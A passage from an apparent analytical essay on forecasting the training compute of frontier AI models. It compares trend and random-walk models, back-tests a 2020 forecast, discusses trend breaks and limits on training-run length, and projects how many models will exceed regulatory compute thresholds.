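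For forecasts of a year or less, temporary scatter is the larger problem. Over several years, the random walk is the better default, with s well below 1.3. The capacity of the leading labs would be a better basis for estimating s than the record, but published estimates cover only three year-ends, which gives two yearly changes. Until more data are available, 0.7 is a cautious choice.

### Where the forecast starts

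The two models also give different central forecasts. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the record at the end of 2028, expects growth of 4x a year and assumes that Grok 4 still held the record in September 2026. If Grok 4 lay on the trend line and deviations are temporary, the record should return to the line, which kept rising while the record stayed the same. The forecast is then 6×10²⁸ FLOP. The random walk starts from the September 2026 record of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, so its forecast is only 1.2×10²⁸ FLOP. The choice of starting point changes the forecast by a factor of five, twice the effect of the interval for the slope.

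Data centres under construction offer a check. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. At a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, a nine-month run on the whole site would reach about 3.5×10²⁸ FLOP. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, or about 4×10²⁸ FLOP in nine months.

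A training run at the lower forecast would take about three months at Hyperion. A run at the higher one would take nearly two sites of that size for nine months each, so a lab would have to train across sites. The check favours the lower starting point but does not rule out the higher one.

### A forecast from June 2020

A back-test applies a forecasting method to old data and compares the result with what happened next. Epoch AI reports that in June 2020, just after GPT-3 appeared, its data would have shown frontier models growing 6.9x a year since 2010 (90% interval 5.9x to 8.0x) and all notable models growing 3.2x a year (2.7x to 3.8x).

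The table extrapolates from GPT-3's 3×10²³ FLOP at these two rates and at their geometric midpoint, 4.7x. The last column gives the lower end of a 90% random-walk range around the 6.9x forecast, calculated with s = 0.7 and ten years of past data.

| Record-holder | Estimate (FLOP) | At 3.2x | At 4.7x | At 6.9x | Random walk, lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2×10²⁵ | 8×10²⁴ | 2.3×10²⁵ | 7×10²⁵ | 8×10²⁴ |
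| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 5×10²⁵ | 1.8×10²⁵ | 7×10²⁵ | 2.7×10²⁶ | 2.2×10²⁵ |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5×10²⁶ | 1.2×10²⁶ | 8×10²⁶ | 5.9×10²⁷ | 2.4×10²⁶ |
| Still Grok 4, September 2026 | 5×10²⁶ | 4.6×10²⁶ | 5×10²⁷ | 5.8×10²⁸ | 1.4×10²⁷ |

Forecasts from the frontier rate were too high by a factor of three for GPT-4, five for Gemini Ultra and twelve for Grok 4. Even the bottom of the rate's confidence interval, 5.9x a year, gave forecasts twice too high for GPT-4 and three times too high for Gemini Ultra, so a forecaster could not have anticipated these errors from the interval. Part of the error came from the selection rule, since a top-10 sample that starts in 2010 includes the start-up effect. The rate for all notable models gave forecasts that were 2.6 to 4.3 times too low for the first three.

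Epoch AI concludes that a forecaster in 2020 would have used growth rates between 3x and 7x, and that the resulting projection was reasonably consistent with GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. This is a fair conclusion, because the projected range contains both models, as well as Grok 4, which nobody had trained when Epoch AI published the comparison. Its midpoint was within 15% of GPT-4 and 40% of Gemini Ultra. The range is also usefully wide, with an upper end 11 times the lower end by GPT-4's release and 20 times by Gemini Ultra's.

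However, the range is not a prediction interval, because its lower end measures typical growth, its upper end measures frontier growth, and neither end has a stated probability. Epoch AI also built the range after it knew the outcomes. A forecaster in 2020 who trusted only the frontier sample would have had no reason to predict growth as low as 3x.

The random-walk range covers the first three outcomes, although it is centred on a rate that was too high. These successes are not independent, because each record builds on the one before. The range misses the fourth outcome, assuming no lab made a larger run in secret. Nobody outside the labs can score a compute forecast for 2026, because there are so few estimates for the past year's leading models.

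A second test uses a real forecast, Epoch AI's May 2024 recommendation of 4–5x a year as the baseline for future growth. Starting from Gemini Ultra, these rates predicted 2.6×10²⁶ to 3.4×10²⁶ FLOP for February 2025, somewhat below Grok 3's 4.6×10²⁶. For July 2025 they predicted 4.5×10²⁶ to 6.5×10²⁶, and Grok 4 used 5×10²⁶. For September 2026 they predicted five to nine times the known record. The forecast was excellent 19 months after Gemini Ultra and looks poor after 33, although the trend may have been the same throughout.

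### Breaks in the trend

All of these forecasts assume that average growth stays constant, so they don't allow for a break, which is a lasting change in the growth rate, such as the slowdown that Epoch AI dates to about 2018. In Epoch AI's tests, a fit with a break beat a plain exponential in all 1,000 bootstrap samples, with or without the AlphaGo models. The start-up effect described earlier may explain some of that result.

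A break improves the fit to past data more than it improves predictions. Without the AlphaGo models, adding a break cut the cross-validation error only from 0.53 to 0.51. Cross-validation here tests how well a line fills gaps between known models, which is easier than predicting the years after the last one.

A break is hard to recognise soon after it happens. In June 2020, about two years into the slowdown, a forecaster who ignored it would have used 6.9x a year and overshot GPT-4 by a factor of three. A forecaster who extended Lyzhov's rate for 2018 to 2020, below 1.4x a year, from GPT-3 would have undershot GPT-4 by a factor of at least 26. Treating a short, flat stretch as the new trend would have been the worse mistake, which is a reason for caution about doing the same with the flat stretch since Grok 4.

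Short periods also give imprecise growth rates. For all notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4x a year, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. When it fitted the data from 2010 onward and allowed the slope to change, the interval for the recent growth rate ran from 3.9x to more than 100,000x a year, because some bootstrap samples placed the change just before the data ended.

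Forecasters can include future breaks without predicting their dates. Suppose breaks arrive at random, on average λ per year, and each changes the yearly growth rate by a typical amount d in natural logs, up or down. A break with u years left before the target date changes the forecast by d × u. Adding up the variance over all possible dates gives

extra variance = λ × d² × t³/3

One break in the growth rate every eight years, with a typical change of 0.5 in its natural log (about the difference between 6.9x and 4.2x), adds a variance of 0.67 to a four-year forecast. The next table compares this with the other sources of error. The slope row measures uncertainty from the present day, and the scatter row uses a rough normal approximation for the running maximum.

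| Source of error | Variance after t years | 90% factor, 1 year | 90% factor, 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, 4x to 6x a year | grows as t² | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Temporary scatter of the record, b = 0.9 | constant | 7 | 7 |
| Lasting yearly shocks, s = 0.7 | grows as t | 3.2 | 10 |
| Breaks, one every eight years | grows as t³ | 1.2 | 3.8 |

Of the four sources of uncertainty, the slope (the published growth rate) contributes the least to a four-year forecast. Breaks in the trend barely matter one year ahead but would dominate forecasts for the late 2030s.

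### The shape of the trend

Even without a sudden break, growth may gradually speed up or slow down. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* refits METR's time horizons with a method from educational testing that estimates both each task's difficulty and each model's ability. Four trends (a straight line, an accelerating curve, a power law and a curve that levels off) fitted the data about equally well.

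The post's two curves give very different dates for when a model will have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human 125 years. The straight line gives July 2032, with a 95% interval of June 2031 to October 2033. The accelerating curve gives December 2029, with an interval of July 2028 to March 2032. Neither interval includes the other curve's central date. Giving the two curves equal weight would produce an interval from about late 2028 to mid-2033, wider than either.

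The data cannot determine which weights are right. In the post, the weights come mainly from the forecaster's prior beliefs. For compute, the main reason to give weight to a slowing curve is that the inputs are physically limited.

### Limits on the length of training runs

One such limit is on training time, which Epoch AI found has grown 1.4x a year for frontier language models since 2020 (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x). This growth cannot continue for long, because chips and algorithms improve during a run, and beyond some length a lab would do better to wait for the improvements before starting. Epoch AI puts the limit at about 8.6 months (6.1 to 14.2) and expects training times to reach it around May 2027. The interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029, so the limit may already apply.

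If training times stop growing and nothing makes up for it, compute growth falls from 5x a year to 5/1.4, or 3.6x. If they stop growing in May 2027, a four-year forecast from July 2025 ends at half the compute it would otherwise reach. Epoch AI notes that developers could compensate by adding chips faster or by spreading a run across several sites.

Epoch AI's own forecasts treat the limit differently. Its 2025 projection of model counts, described below, starts from a 100-day run and assumes that run length grows only 13% a year in the median case, because competition pushes labs to release models often. Most of the projected growth comes from investment, which rises about 3x a year until the largest cluster costs $200 billion in 2030. In both analyses, longer runs add less growth in future, but a forecaster who subtracts the limit from a trend should check that the trend does not already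 include it.

### When the next record comes and how large it is

Forecasting the record on a given date requires predicting separately when new records will appear and how large they will be. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, tested this approach on speedruns, in which players try to finish a computer game as quickly as possible. They chose speedruns because the data are plentiful, with 1,731 records in 25 categories.

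They found that improvements shrink as records accumulate. If R_k is the kth record time in a category, the model is

log(log(R_k / R_(k+1))) = α + β × log k + error

The inner logarithm measures the relative improvement, and β sets how fast that improvement shrinks. The average β was −1.3, so the typical improvement falls by about 60% each time the number of records doubles. Erdil and Sevilla estimated α and β for all the categories together, letting each category's values vary around a common average, so the estimates for a category with few records also drew on data from the others.

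They fitted the model to the first ten records in each category and predicted the 1,481 improvements that followed. The model's mean absolute error was 0.59%, against 0.77% for the usual alternative of predicting no improvement, which is hard to beat. The gap was much smaller on squared errors, at 3.20% against 3.33%, because a few very large improvements dominate the squared errors and every method missed them.

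The forecast of the record on a given date also used simulated waits between records, based on past waits. Eight weeks ahead, the combined method had an error of 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for predicting no change.

Erdil and Sevilla then applied the size model to 1,552 improvements across 435 machine-learning benchmarks, and it again beat a prediction of no improvement. Here β was only −0.57, so typical improvements shrank by about a third per doubling. The scatter was larger, implying a 90% range of a factor of about 6 each way for a single improvement. They conclude that sudden large improvements are unlikely but cannot be ruled out.

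Shrinking improvements make sense for speedruns, because no one can finish a game in zero time. Compute has no similar limit, and the four jumps since GPT-4 (1.1x, 2.3x, 9.2x and 1.1x) show no clear decline. In the linear drift model with b at 0.9, the median jump is 1.9x however long it has been since the last record. A 90% range for the next record is 1.05 to 15 times Grok 4's compute, or about 5.3×10²⁶ to 7×10²⁷ FLOP.

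One public guess about a future run falls well inside this range. In the LessWrong discussion that backslashN started, Vladimir_Nesov suggested about 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP for a pretraining run that Anthropic has delayed until January 2027. If that run set the next record, it would use three times as much compute as Grok 4, and the drift model gives a 30% chance of a jump at least that large. Nesov had earlier expected 6×10²⁷ FLOP, but that figure counted operations in a less precise number format. Forecasts should state the format, because a chip performs more operations per second at lower precision.

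### How many models will be near the frontier

Regulators often need to know how many models exceed a threshold more than they need to know the size of the largest one. Kumar and Manning forecast this number for both fixed thresholds and thresholds tied to the largest run so far. They project the world's total AI compute, assign 30–40% of it to training released models, and divide that among size classes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. They draw the largest run's share of all training compute at random between about 5% and 50%.

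The number of models above a fixed threshold depends strongly on growth. The forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148). For thresholds tied to the frontier, growth mostly cancels out because the threshold rises with the models, so the median forecast of 14 to 16 models a year hardly changes. The uncertainty in that count comes largely from the share of all training compute that goes to the largest run. If that run takes half, few other models can be close to it, but if it takes 5%, up to twenty could be the same size.

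The interval for growth is probably too narrow. Kumar and Manning averaged two estimates of total growth, 6.3x a year from past data and 3.4x from a separate forecast, giving the forecast three times as much weight. The average is 4.1x, to which they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The resulting 90% range, about 3.3x to 4.9x, excludes the 6.3x estimate. They also show results for other weights.

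They tested the model on 2020 to 2023, and all 24 observed counts fell inside the 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence that the future intervals will hold, but the model's parameters came from 2017 to 2023 data, which includes the test years. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast had a stricter test, which used data up to 2022 or 2019 to predict the counts for 2024. The average error across four thresholds was 5 models for the two-year predictions and 8.5 for the five-year predictions. This test checked the extrapolation of past compute growth but not the investment assumptions that the forecast relies on.

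Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with alternative scenarios of 10 and 80. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the same date is 24. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data. Both may also be too high, because Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

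The rate at which models pass a threshold tied to the record also varies within a year. It rises while a record stands, because other models catch up, and falls when a new record raises the threshold. In the drift model with growth of 4x a year and b at 0.9, the rate at which models pass a tenth of a standing record increases almost fivefold each year. Regulators who plan for 15 models a year should expect more during a long wait for a new record, such as the one since Grok 4, if ordinary models have kept growing.

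### What a compute forecast should report

The table below uses the method and data up to September 2026 to forecast the record at the end of 2028. It illustrates how to report such a forecast, and a forecaster who knew more about the labs' plans could narrow the range.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Compute of the largest training run, including post-training, whether or not the developer discloses it |
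| Selection rule | Start from the running maximum; growth of 4x a year, from models in the top 10 at release |
| Number of releases | About 20 a year, assumed constant; compute known for roughly a tenth of leading models since mid-2025 |
| Central forecast | 1.2×10²⁸ FLOP |
| 90% prediction interval | 1.5×10²⁷ to 9×10²⁸ FLOP (random walk, s = 0.7, six years of data) |
| Back-test coverage | Three of four outcomes, all from one forecast date in 2020 |
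| Chance of no new record by the end of 2027 | 14% with b = 0.9, 37% with b = 1.8 |

The quantity comes first because readers may want a forecast of something other than compute. Labs have begun to discuss limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) publishes Anthropic's loss curve and notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A compute forecast can't replace a loss forecast, because better algorithms lower the loss at the same compute.

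A forecaster who expects the number of releases to grow should add the entry term to typical growth, but not to a frontier rate that already includes it.

Reaching the upper end of the prediction interval would take between two and three sites the size of Hyperion for nine months each. A forecaster who considers that impossible by 2028 should cut the interval off below that level and say so. The lower end needs a similar check, because a random walk can produce values below the current record, which is impossible for a later record. With a longer list of hardware plans, the upper limit could become part of the model.

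Back-test coverage is the share of past outcomes that fell inside the stated intervals. Four-year forecasts overlap heavily, so the period since 2010 contains only about four independent tests. A method whose 90% intervals contain the outcome only half the time would pass all four about 6% of the time, and three or more about 31% of the time. One-year forecasts provide more tests and would show whether the scatter is too small, but they do little to test for breaks. The forecaster should also use the database as it stood on each past date, because later additions and revised estimates were not available then.

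Readers who know in advance the chance of no new record are less likely to interpret a year without one as a slowdown. The figures in the table use the drift model with typical growth of 4x a year. In that model, they do not depend on how much time has passed since Grok 4.

These forecasts refer to the true record, which the public may not see. If outsiders can estimate compute for only a tenth of new models, the chance that Grok 4 is still the largest known run at the end of 2027 is 28% with b at 0.9 and 73% with b at 1.8. Ritchie points out that companies already calculate their compute figures for regulators and could publish them immediately. If they did, the lack of a new known record would suggest that no larger run had taken place, whereas now it may only reflect missing disclosures.
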